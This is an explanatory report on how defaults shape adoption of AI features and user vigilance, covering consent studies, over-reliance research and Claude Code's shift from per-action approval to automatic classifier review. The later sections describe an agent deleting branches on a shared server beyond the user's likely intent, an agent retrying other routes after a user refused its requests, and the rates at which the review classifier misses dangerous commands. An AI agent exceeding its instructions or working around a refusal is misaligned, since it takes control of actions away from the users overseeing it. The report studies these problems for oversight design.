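Even the default's effect may not be stable. *Defaults versus framing* (Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues, 2023) repeated the researchers' follow-up experiment, in which people picked "yes" or "no", with 1,920 participants instead of 235. Consent was 60.5% when notices were the default and 61.1% when they were not. Wording mattered far more, with 91.7% agreeing under the positive sentence and 28.9% under the negative one. With the positive sentence alone, the default raised consent from 88.6% to 93.1%. Some people may have misread the negative version, where "no" means yes to notices,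 and this could have hidden an effect of the default. In a second test, about organ-donation information, the article's results section reports 50.2% consent with opt-out and 37.3% with opt-in, though its abstract says the test found no default effect. Forecasts for an AI feature should therefore be based on the exact wording users will see. A switch labelled "Turn off summaries" can leave a different number of people with the feature on than one labelled "Show summaries", even with the same starting position.

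Habit can also outweigh a default. In *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021) showed 228 people in Britain eight invented news sites, each with a request to allow tracking. Selecting "Agree" in advance had no clear effect, since people agreed in 93.8% of cases and only 4% of participants ever varied their answer. A second experiment, with 255 people, reversed the designs. Selecting "Do Not Agree" in advance doubled the odds of refusal, and putting "Agree" behind a "Manage options" button raised them about two and a half times. In both experiments, people read none of the text in about 40% of the requests. The researchers suspect that everyday browsing has trained people to agree. If so, a default towards agreement would change few people's answers. Habit could likewise limit the effect of a default on an AI feature's setup screen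 if it looks like every other screen with a large "Continue" button.

Layout had a similar influence on real browsing. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025), a field experiment with cookie banners, found that users accepted all cookies more than half the time when the design did not push them either way. Farronato and colleagues report in another version of the study that putting an option behind an extra click moved many people to the options still in view, while purely visual changes had much less effect. Users also often closed the banner without choosing. If people can close a feature's setup screen in the same way, the setting that then applies, like the one that follows "Not Now" on the iPhone, could affect a large group.

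*Reconsidering Privacy Choices* reports that repeated exposure made defaults more powerful in privacy decisions. Telling people that they could reverse the decision also increased the effect of protective defaults. A note on the setup screen saying "You can change this later" may therefore leave more people on the default.

### The numbers for AI settings

The largest count of AI settings comes from *Who sets the consent signal?*, for which Lawenda crawled 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026, looking for signals that AI companies should not train on their pages. Some vendors set this signal by default, which protects the site owner's content instead of switching an AI feature on.

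| Vendor | What it provides | Who switches the refusal on | Share of its sites with the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IdoSell | Online shops | The vendor | 95.2% |
| Shoptet | Online shops | The vendor | 60.3% to 67.0% |
| Cloudflare | Website delivery and protection | The owner | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace | Website building | The owner | 0.19% |

The IdoSell figure covers Polish shops, and the Shoptet range covers the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Hungary.

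These figures are associations, and the contrast may partly reflect who chooses each platform, since a Polish shopkeeper on IdoSell may feel differently about AI training than a photographer on Squarespace. The evidence for Shoptet is stronger. Archived pages show that the refusal appeared on 23 of 25 sampled shops between August and September 2026, which is hard to explain except by a single change to the platform. However, the archived pages don't show how many of those owners would have added the refusal themselves.

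Two features of the method also exaggerate the contrast. Lawenda identified the shop platforms from the same file that contains the refusal, so a shop that had replaced the file did not count as one of the vendor's sites. The method therefore probably overstates how often shops keep the default. The list of sites came from Common Crawl, an archive whose crawler skips sites that block it. The ready-made file that Cloudflare's customers can switch on blocks that crawler, and in a random sample of Slovak domains, 46 of the 47 sites using the file were missing from the list. Cloudflare's true share could be several times higher than 2.09%, but would still be far below 60%.

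Only about 1% of Shoptet's shops carried a signal permitting every use. The other shops without the default had no signal, and Lawenda's data do not show whether their owners had removed it. The Shoptet figure therefore does not establish that more than a third of owners rejected the default.

The most useful figures on AI features come from Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. After a backlash against its AI plans, Mozilla added a control that turns off some or all of the browser's AI features. Enzor-DeMeo (2026), Mozilla's chief executive, reports in the essay *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* that in the months after the launch about 1% of users turned AI off completely and 3% turned off particular features. Users were more likely to turn off features that seemed close to generative AI, while most found features like translation useful. Even if the two groups do not overlap,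 about 96% of users left the settings unchanged.

Enzor-DeMeo says it would be a mistake to conclude that people love AI, and he is right. Some users may never have heard of the control. Others may not have minded features they never opened, or may have stopped using Firefox and so not been counted as turning AI off. He doesn't say how many people used the AI features, which would have been better evidence of interest. The website figures also don't show how many owners oppose or welcome AI training, even though refusals appear on 95% of IdoSell's shops and are rare on Squarespace.

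People who want to turn a feature off may leave it on because they cannot find the setting. Ramokapane, Mazeli and Rashid (2019), in *Skip, Skip, Skip, Accept!!!*, gave 27 smartphone users tasks involving features that manufacturers had switched on, such as location services and Google Assistant. The participants had limited awareness of these features, and even those who knew about one could not always find its controls. The sample is too small to provide a rate for a forecast, but the study shows why the opt-out rate can be low even when people dislike a feature.

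A company that wants people to use a feature can also work against a default-off setting. Willis examined American rules that made bank overdraft coverage opt-in and found that firms could systematically undermine the default. The software equivalent is a prompt that returns every week until the user accepts. A forecast for default-off should therefore state how often users will be prompted to turn the feature on.

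### A forecast for 100 million users

Suppose an email service with 100 million users is adding AI summaries of long threads. The number of people who will have them on depends on three shares, given here with invented figures: the share who notice the setting and think about it (30%), the share who want summaries (50%), and the share of people wanting a change who get round to making it (40%). For simplicity, the example assumes that people who notice the setting are as likely to want summaries as everyone else.

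Under default-off, the people with summaries are those who notice the setting, want them and switch them on:

100 million × 30% × 50% × 40% = 6 million.

Under default-on, everyone has them except those who notice the setting, don't want them and switch them off. That group is also 6 million people, so 94 million have them. If everyone must choose and picks what they want, 50 million have them, even though people's preferences are the same in all three cases.

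People who have summaries enabled will see one only if they receive long threads, and some will scroll past it. In the table, "exposed" means that a person sees at least one summary in a month. "Actively using" means that the person also does something that shows interest, such as expanding a summary or asking for a new one.

| Millions of people | Default-off | Required choice | Default-on |
|---|---|---|---|
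| Enabled | 6.0 | 50.0 | 94.0 |
| Exposed in a month | 5.4 | 30.0 | 47.6 |
| Actively using in a month | 4.3 | 12.0 | 13.8 |

The two lower rows depend on further assumptions. Of the people who want summaries, 60% receive a long thread in a given month, and 40% of those actively use the summaries. Of the people who don't want them, 40% receive a long thread, and 10% of those actively use the summaries. The 6 million who would switch summaries on themselves are the most interested, so 90% of them see a summary and 80% of those actively use it.

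Default-on enables the feature for nearly 16 times as many people as default-off, but it exposes only about 9 times as many and produces about 3 times as many active users. A company that wants to show high usage has a reason to quote the top row. Compared with a required choice, default-on adds 44 million people to the enabled count but fewer than 2 million to the active count.

The share of people who notice the setting deserves the most scrutiny because it can change quickly. If only 10% notice, 2 million people have the feature on under default-off and 98 million under default-on, which is close to the highest Cloudflare figure and to what Mozilla saw. If a prominent notice raises the share to 80%, the totals are 16 million and 84 million. A developer can estimate this share by counting how many people open the settings page, though some may open it without considering the feature.

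The required-choice figure is the least certain. In the search experiment, hardly anyone chose to switch engines, so many people who would come to like summaries might decline them at setup. The cookie experiments suggest that people may instead press "Agree" out of habit. Showing a sample summary before the question would give people something to judge, but the question's wording and layout would still affect their answers.

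To calculate how many failures could occur, the developer needs exposure, defined earlier as the number of summaries people read. If each exposed person reads 20 summaries a month, the monthly total is 108 million under default-off, 600 million with a required choice and 952 million under default-on. Under default-on, 33.8 million people a month see summaries without actively using them, compared with 1.1 million under default-off.

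## Estimating how closely users will check the output

The number of errors people catch in the summaries they see depends on how closely they check them, which is harder to predict than how many people have the feature on.

An AI summary works like a default because it stands unless the reader acts. A user decides once whether to keep the feature, then decides with each summary whether to open the thread it summarizes. Economists have mostly studied the first decision and researchers on AI advice the second, so an estimate of vigilance has to draw on both fields.

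### The drop-out effect

A better default can give people a reason to stop examining their options. *Defaults and Attention* (Caplin and Martin, 2012) calls this the "drop-out effect". When a policymaker replaces an arbitrary default with a good one, people who would have accepted any default do better, but some who would have studied the options now accept the default without checking it.

In the worked example, a person chooses between two options, only one of which is good. Looking carefully gives them one or two clues, each with a 75% chance of being right. In the full model people decide how hard to look, but the logic is the same if they can only spend a fixed amount of effort to get the clues or go without them. The table shows the chance of ending up with the good option.

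| | Arbitrary default | Good default |
|---|---|---|
| Accept without looking | 50% | 66.7% |
| Look first | 75% | 78.1% |
| Gain from looking | 25 points | 11.5 points |

A better default can lead to worse decisions even when everyone behaves sensibly. Suppose someone finds the effort of looking as bad as a 20-point drop in their chance of getting the good option. With the arbitrary default, this person looks and gets the good option 75% of the time. With the good default, looking is no longer worth the effort, and the success rate drops to 66.7%. The person is still better off, because 66.7 with no effort beats 75 minus 20.

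The same arithmetic applies to a message summary. Suppose, with invented figures, that one summary in a thousand is wrong, that an error costs the reader $5, and that opening the thread would catch half the errors. Checking saves a quarter of a cent per summary, which justifies less than half a second of checking for someone who values their time at $20 an hour. If the developer makes the summaries ten times more accurate, only a twentieth of a second is justified. People who tire of an agent's approval prompts may be making a similar calculation. Readers don't count the value of an error report to the developer and other users, so even sensible users will check less than the developer needs them to.

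Caplin and Martin tested the idea on 53 students at New York University. In each of 36 rounds, a student picked the largest of three sums, each made of twenty numbers written out in words. The screen preselected the first sum, and the students knew whether it had a 33%, 40% or 50% chance of being the largest. In the three rounds that counted for payment, a correct answer earned $8 and a wrong one $4. Students who spent less than nine seconds did no better than they would have by accepting the default, so the researchers classed rounds of eight seconds or less as inattentive.

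| Chance that the default is best | Inattentive rounds | Correct when inattentive | Correct when attentive | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 31% | 37% | 63% | 55% |
| 40% | 38% | 39% | 65% | 55% |
| 50% | 49% | 47% | 67% | 58% |

With the better default, students scored higher in both attentive and inattentive rounds, but their overall score barely changed because they paid attention less often. Based on these figures, the overall score with the best default would have been about 61% if the share of inattentive rounds had stayed at 31%. In the published version, Caplin and Martin (2017) conclude that a good default can lose its whole benefit when people stop paying attention. Every student faced all three defaults, so differences between students cannot explain the result.

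Another 42 students had to choose with nothing preselected. When all three sums were equally likely to be the largest, 24% of their rounds were inattentive, compared with 31% under the arbitrary default. The model predicts no difference, since an arbitrary default carries no information, so having to choose seems to make people pay a little more attention. Requiring a choice at setup may therefore make users consider that decision more carefully, but this result gives no reason to expect them to read the feature's summaries more closely after hundreds of uses.

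The students also knew exactly how good the default was. Most people who use an AI feature don't know its error rate, and may stop checking its output long before it is accurate enough to justify stopping.

### Where the saved attention goes

Less checking isn't always harmful. In *The Double Dividend of Attention-Releasing Policies* (Altmann, Grunewald and Radbruch, 2024), 840 people completed ten one-minute rounds, dividing each minute between two tasks. One task was to find the largest of five sums, with one answer preselected, and the other was a memory game. The preselected answer was right 20% of the time for some participants and 80% for others, and the instructions told participants which rate applied to them.

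With the good default, people spent 13.2 seconds on the sums instead of 17.7, and ignored them altogether in 22.4% of rounds, up from 15.8%. This is the drop-out effect again, but here people did better at both tasks. They got 87.0% of the sums right, up from 73.6%, and earned 22% more from the memory game. For the quarter of participants who were best at the sums, almost all of the gain came from the memory game.

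The two experiments differ mainly in how accurate the default became. Caplin and Martin's best default was right half the time, which is worse than an attentive student could do, whereas a default that is right 80% of the time does better than many people would on their own. Users who stop checking an accurate AI feature may therefore be using their time well. But they put the time they save into other things and the remaining errors go unreported, so a developer who relies on users to find those errors cannot count the time saved as oversight.

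Altmann and colleagues also tried making the sums shorter while keeping the default poor. People then spent even less time on the sums, 10.9 seconds, but ignored them in only about 8% of rounds and got 89.3% right. This suggests that making each check easier can raise vigilance without asking for more effort. An email summary could link each claim to its source sentence, so that checking a date takes one click.

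### Bad defaults that nobody leaves

A designer may hope that opt-outs will reveal a bad default, because the people it suits badly will notice and switch. The American Medicare programme provides a test of this, with much more at stake than in a message summary. It randomly assigns many older people on low incomes to a drug insurance plan, which they can leave for another. The assigned plan may cover most of the medicines a person takes or only a few.

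Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues (2021), in *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects*, found that when the default changed from staying in the old plan to moving to a new one, 96% of people went along with it. Fewer than 10% made an active choice, however well or badly the new plan suited them. The gap between the best-matched and worst-matched people was only 2.3 percentage points, and according to the paper's introduction, the best-matched were slightly more likely to choose, though they had less reason to.

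The bad matches did harm. Drug spending fell by 12.6% among people moved to poorly matched plans and by 4.3% among those moved to well-matched ones, a pattern that lasted for at least two years. The losses included medicines for chronic conditions. A person whose plan doesn't cover a medicine finds out at the pharmacy, yet most did not switch. Someone misled by a fluent summary may never find out, so a bad AI default is probably even less likely to drive people away.

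The taxi passengers described earlier did respond to a poor default, since more of them rejected the preset tips when these were higher. But they saw the price on the screen as they paid and could change it immediately. An insurance plan is more complicated to replace, and its members are older and poorer than the average email user, so the 10% figure does not carry over to email software. But there too, a low opt-out rate can coexist with serious harm.

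Brot-Goldberg and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of the variation in who chose actively came from temporary changes in the same person's attention. Age, health and the other characteristics in standard Medicare records explained about 3%. If users of AI features are similar, a developer will struggle to identify reliably careful users in advance and depend on them to catch errors.

### Advice on request and advice unasked

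Default-off may not protect vigilance, even though someone who has to ask for AI output is at least thinking about it. The most direct evidence comes from five experiments with 3,132 participants, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). Participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the Italian cartoon *Momo*, and could leave any unanswered. The researchers chose details that a language model was likely to invent, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

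In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions. When people had a button to consult the AI, they declined 6% and 3%. A later experiment also recorded confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Confidence averaged 30 without AI and 76 with it, although the people with AI gave far fewer correct answers.

The last two experiments come closest to comparing default-off with default-on. In one, participants had to request the advice, and in the other it appeared beside every question. In both experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

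| | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Shown unasked, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Shown unasked, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Requiring people to request advice, rather than showing it automatically, made little difference. They requested it for an average of 5.3 of the six questions, or 4.5 when money was at stake, and almost stopped saying "I don't know", just as they did when the advice appeared automatically. Without AI, 28% of answers were correct, compared with 11% with it, so the advice must have led some people to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have answered correctly.

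The experiment gives no sign that people who ask for AI output will treat it with more suspicion, which weakens part of the case for opt-in as a safeguard. Default-off still limits harm, mainly by keeping exposure low. Everyone in the request group had the button in front of them and needed only one click, but a default-off feature in a settings menu takes much more effort to turn on, so far fewer people will use it.

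The comparison is limited because the researchers tested AI that people requested and AI shown unasked in separate experiments. They randomly assigned people to have AI or not, but not to one experiment or the other. The groups without AI gave similar answers in both experiments, which makes the comparison reasonable, but it can't show whether the difference of a few points in correct answers is real. The researchers also don't know whether anyone looked up the answers elsewhere. The task was film trivia with a few cents at stake, so the results may not apply to something like a message about a hospital appointment.

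The largest limit is that the advice was deliberately wrong. People should follow good advice, and they might be more or less cautious with a tool that is usually right. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school varied whether the AI was right in three experiments with more than 1,300 participants in total (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). Gizmodo's *Cognitive surrender is a new and useful term* reports that people who chose to consult the AI accepted 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They therefore distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly, and using the AI was again optional.

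Incentives and feedback can partly restore users' caution. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, a 20-cent bonus combined with immediate feedback on each answer raised the rejection rate for faulty advice from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Few AI features can offer such feedback, and a reader who acts on a wrong summary may learn of the error days later, if ever.

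Earlier results were more favorable to opt-in. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies in which people relied less on AI and performed better, but took longer, when it was available only on request or appeared after a delay. One click may add too little friction to have that effect.

### Reading the source first

The order in which people see information can matter more than who switched the AI feature on. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 Americans four Amazon products with customer reviews and an AI summary of reviews. Half saw the summary first and half saw the reviews first. The researchers wrote a positive and a negative version of each summary. Participants rated the product on a five-point scale after each piece of information.

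The researchers estimated that a summary moved opinions about 0.4 points in its own direction when it came after the reviews, and about 0.9 points when it came before them. The reviews had about the same influence in either order. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, people moved further towards the reviews. Negative summaries had more influence than positive ones, especially when they came first.

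Participants did not always recognise the summary's influence on them. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it influenced them more than the reviews did in about 27%. A warning that AI can make mistakes would have little effect on these people, because they already say they distrust AI.

Gmail puts its summary above the thread and Amazon puts its summary before the reviews, the order that gave summaries the most influence in the experiment. That influence could be stronger in real use, because every participant eventually saw the reviews, while an email user can stop at the summary. On the other hand, the experiment's summaries were more one-sided than real ones, and participants were imagining a purchase for a friend. A developer who wants to keep a summary feature default-on could still test putting the summary below the latest message.

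A stricter version of the same idea is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's assessment from the start, while the others recorded their own diagnosis before seeing it and could then revise. Those who decided first agreed with the AI less often, rarely changed their minds after seeing its assessment, and took no longer over each case.

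Radiologists who made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong. The AI was more accurate than they were, so this led them to miss some correct diagnoses. They also found the AI less useful, and were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. Deciding first reduces reliance on the AI, so it helps only when people would otherwise rely on it too much.

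Two later experiments had mixed results. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people scored arousals, which are brief disturbances of sleep, with AI either from the start or as a later quality check. The later check gave much more accurate counts and reduced undercounting by about 24 percentage points, but many users preferred to have the AI from the start. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), people doing a pathology task had their own assessment before they saw the AI's, but they still moved on average about halfway to the AI's, whether or not that improved their assessment.

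Asking users to enter their own view before they see the AI's output suits work that requires them to make a judgement anyway, such as marking essays or screening job applications. A feature for such work can be on for everyone and still hold back its output until then. The method doesn't suit message summaries, because users would have to read the thread first, which the summary is meant to save them from doing.

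### Separating the default from the user

The earlier example of selection assumed that a default changes nobody's habits. A forecast also has to allow for users who relax when the feature comes switched on. Take the email service again, with invented rates of noticing errors. Under default-off, 5.4 million people see summaries in a month, and suppose they notice 30% of errors. Under default-on, suppose the same people relax a little and notice 25%, while the other 42.2 million who now see summaries notice 10%. Average vigilance becomes

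(5.4 × 25% + 42.2 × 10%) / 47.6 = 11.7%.

The average has fallen by 18 points, but the original users are only 5 points less vigilant. If the default had not changed their habits, the average would still have fallen to 12.3%, so nearly all of the drop comes from selection.

People who opt in may not check more closely than everyone else. PsyPost's headline finding was that people with high trust in AI were more vulnerable to its mistakes, and such people may be the first to switch a feature on. If the 5.4 million enthusiasts noticed 8% of errors and everyone else noticed 12%, the average would be higher under default-on, at 11.5%. The Medicare data point the other way. When an insurance plan closed, 25.6% of the people who had originally chosen it made an active choice again, compared with 7.7% of those whom the programme had placed in it. People who choose once may pay more attention in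 general, though choosing a plan is not the same as checking its details.

Skill also matters. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on a task about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, the tutors gave a wrong answer 66% of the time and the online recruits 75.5%. Turning a feature on by default may therefore reduce vigilance less in a professional tool, used only by people who know the work, than in a product for the general public. But the tutors' error rate was still high, so developers can't count on expertise to solve the problem.

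The remedy for low vigilance depends on its cause. If the default makes people careless, a different placement or a required choice might help the same users check more. If the default has mainly brought in people who were never going to check, the developer will need another way to find errors. A company that assigns the default at random, as in the Afghan savings study, can find out which is happening among its own users.

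### Measuring vigilance

Asking users whether they check the output is easy but unreliable. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans, many of whom said they check, for example against other websites. They may well do so sometimes, but the 36 people who supervised an AI agent on programming tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of a defect and misread it.

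A better method is to plant errors and count how many of them users accept. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a test by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

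A software team can do the same with staff or volunteers who have agreed to see some false summaries, correcting each one straight afterwards. With 200 planted errors and a detection rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points either way, if the tests are independent. The test will probably overestimate how many errors users catch, because volunteers know that someone is watching, and because people stay alert more easily when errors appear in three cases out of ten than in one in a thousand.

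The test should include correct output too. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) scores people separately on cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. A total count of rejections combines rejections of correct and wrong answers. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and users accept 93% of the correct ones and 80% of the wrong ones, as in Shaw and Nave's experiments. They will reject 83 answers, 63 of them correct. A dashboard showing only the 8% rejection rate could make users look far more vigilant than they are.

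A team can also find out what the AI changed by recording each person's answer before showing the AI's. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) does this with quiz teams, whose members agree on a guess and then see the AI's suggestions before giving a final answer. This makes it easy to distinguish errors the quiz team had already made from errors it took from the AI. But deciding first also reduces reliance on the AI, so this design will tend to underestimate how often people follow wrong advice in ordinary use.

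For writing tools, a simpler measure is the share of accepted suggestions that contain an error. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) used this measure to compare people writing cover letters who had a "structural" understanding of their writing assistant (how it works inside) with those who had a "functional" one (what it does). The structural group accepted more faulty suggestions. The difference in the share was only marginally significant, but it is a reason to measure the effect of user training before relying on it. Some participants accepted a suggestion and then fixed it, so the team should check the final text as well as the accepted suggestions.

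The time users take before accepting an output is the easiest sign of checking to collect, since telemetry can often record it. A team can set a threshold with Caplin and Martin's method by planting errors, sorting the responses by time taken, and finding the shortest time at which people catch more errors than they would by accepting everything. Any acceptance faster than that is very unlikely to involve a real check. A slow acceptance is much weaker evidence that the user checked properly, because they may have been distracted or running the wrong check. For message summaries, the telemetry could also record how often people reply to or archive a thread without opening it.

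## Setting the default for actions an agent takes

A wrong summary does no harm until someone acts on it, but an agent can do harm by itself. Something has to stop a bad action before it runs or make it reversible. The default determines whether the user, a set of rules, another model or nobody does this.

### Four ways to control an agent

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a program's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those matching a pattern, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. The four main ways of controlling an agent would treat that command differently.

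| Option | Who decides | What happens to the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | The user, at that moment | The agent waits for the user to read the command and answer |
| Standing rules | The user or an administrator, in advance | A rule allows it, forbids it or refers it to the user |
| Automatic review | A second model | The model blocks it, because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible |
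| No checks | Nobody | It runs immediately |

Most products combine these options. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent can read a project's files freely but must ask before most edits, commands and network connections. Users can answer "Yes, and don't ask again", which turns a single approval into a standing rule, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. They can also ask for a plan and approve it before the agent changes anything. A *sandbox* limits what an action can reach, for example by cutting off the network. It works whether or not anyone is paying attention, but users have to configure it for each new thing the agent needs to do.

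Anthropic calls its automatic review "auto mode". Claude Code first applies any standing rules. It then lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, and sends most other actions to a model called the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

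The version that Anthropic described in March 2026 had two stages. A fast filter screened actions first, and the classifier then reasoned at greater length about those it flagged. On its own, the filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. Adding the second stage cut the share of ordinary actions wrongly blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of real cases missed to 17%. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Users know best what they agreed to, which is a reason to ask them about some actions.

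Every option, including asking for approval by default, also needs a rule for what happens when nobody answers. *Claude Code* (Alders, 2026) describes an update of 1 July 2026 that gave users about 60 seconds to answer a question before the agent could continue without them. By contrast, when Claude Code runs in Manual mode from a script, with nobody at the keyboard, it denies any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged another way to approve it.

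### How Claude Code's default changed

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced automatic review in March as a research preview for the Team plan, with business and developer accounts to follow. Users had to enable it and then select it. Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026) reports that the option became available in the first week of June to customers who use the company's models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services.

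On 7 August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on individual and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Enterprise and cloud customers still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change. By 28 September, that exception had ended. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) reported that auto mode was the default from version 2.1.283, and Anthropic's documentation confirms that this applies to every plan and provider, for sessions that a person starts in a terminal or in the VS Code editor.

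In late October, the change spread beyond programming when Anthropic began making automatic review the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Anthropic's list of changes, a setup command for developers who build their own agents also began selecting automatic review by default on 4 November.

As of December 2026, Claude Code still starts in Manual mode for organisations with settings for American medical-privacy law, for models that auto mode does not support, and for unattended runs with no mode set. Administrators can also choose another starting mode or disable auto mode.

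People who had chosen a starting mode themselves kept it, though Claude Code asked some of them once whether they wanted to switch. Everyone else saw a notice and started in auto mode. That included people who liked Manual mode but had no reason to select it while it was the default, because their settings looked the same as those of people who had never considered the choice. Anthropic had written in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, so the new default applied to some of the people it suited least, unless they acted on the notice.

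### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* is the tendency to stop reading prompts closely after answering many of them. Gomes and McPeak cited it as a reason not to ask users about everything when they announced a similar automatic review for the programming tool Cursor. Anthropic's main evidence is that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March, but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

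The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless, because most commands are safe and careful users would approve them too. Suppose that one command in a thousand is dangerous, an invented figure. A reviewer who refused every dangerous command and no others would approve 99.9% of commands. Users refuse 30 in a thousand, so at least 29 of those refusals must have some other reason, such as disliking the agent's approach.

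The comparison with plans has a similar problem. People can reject a plan because they want a different design, and they lose little by doing so because no work has started. The 39% shows that users will push back on the direction of the work, but not that they would spot a dangerous step in the plan.

Users' settings are better evidence that approval prompts were failing. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had either run Claude Code without checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with no checks. In June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules allowing shell commands, and most of those rules were very broad, such as one that let the agent run any Python program. Firefox users rarely changed their AI settings, but an unwanted feature is easier to ignore than a prompt that keeps interrupting.

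Users were therefore officially required to approve each action by default, but many worked under looser rules. A fair comparison has to set automatic review against what people did under the old default, including the rules they wrote to get around it.

Even attentive users can make bad decisions when a prompt tells them too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with how agents handled users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had turned prompts off, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often approval works, but they do show that well-rested users would still make some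 bad decisions.

Refusing an agent's requests can also be frustrating. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes a user who refused several requests, watched the agent try another route each time, and could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit. The paper gives no rate of fatigue, but it suggests that users may approve requests repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or a wish to get on with the work, which makes repeated approval a poor measure of trust.

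### One dangerous command among many safe ones

To measure vigilance directly, Anthropic planted errors in a coding study. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a specially built workspace. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

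The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Automatic review blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that review blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people refused only 6 that review allowed. By subtraction, people and review both stopped 137.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Review allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
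| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the model could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 (937 + 6), or 89.6%. Asking the person about every action would have added 0.6 percentage points to what review achieved alone.

The gain is small partly because people and the model tended to miss the same commands. People refused 14.6% of the commands that the model's review blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If they had refused 14.6% of both, they would have caught about 17 of the 116 commands that the review allowed, instead of 6. Two checks that miss the same cases add less protection than their separate success rates suggest.

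Giving users the final decision can remove most of the protection that model review provides. If the model referred every suspicious command to users, and they answered as the testers did, they would approve 800 of the 937. Only 137 would stay blocked, or 13% of all the dangerous commands. This is a pessimistic case, since real users might look harder at a command if told that a model had objected to it. Auto mode reduces the risk by returning a blocked action to the agent first, though users can still approve blocked actions from a list.

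Vigilance also fell during the session. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the rate for automatic review stayed level. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how programmers supervise agents, lists the same pattern as a hypothesis for future research. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the planted command. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been people who click faster. Fatigue also explains only part of the failure, because the refusal rate was low even early on.

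### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic ran this study on its own product, and it benefits when customers leave agents running longer. The study doesn't list the planted commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was or whether the commands resembled those the classifier had learned to block. In a blog post, Willison (2026) accepted that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands that review missed and asked for more independent confirmation.

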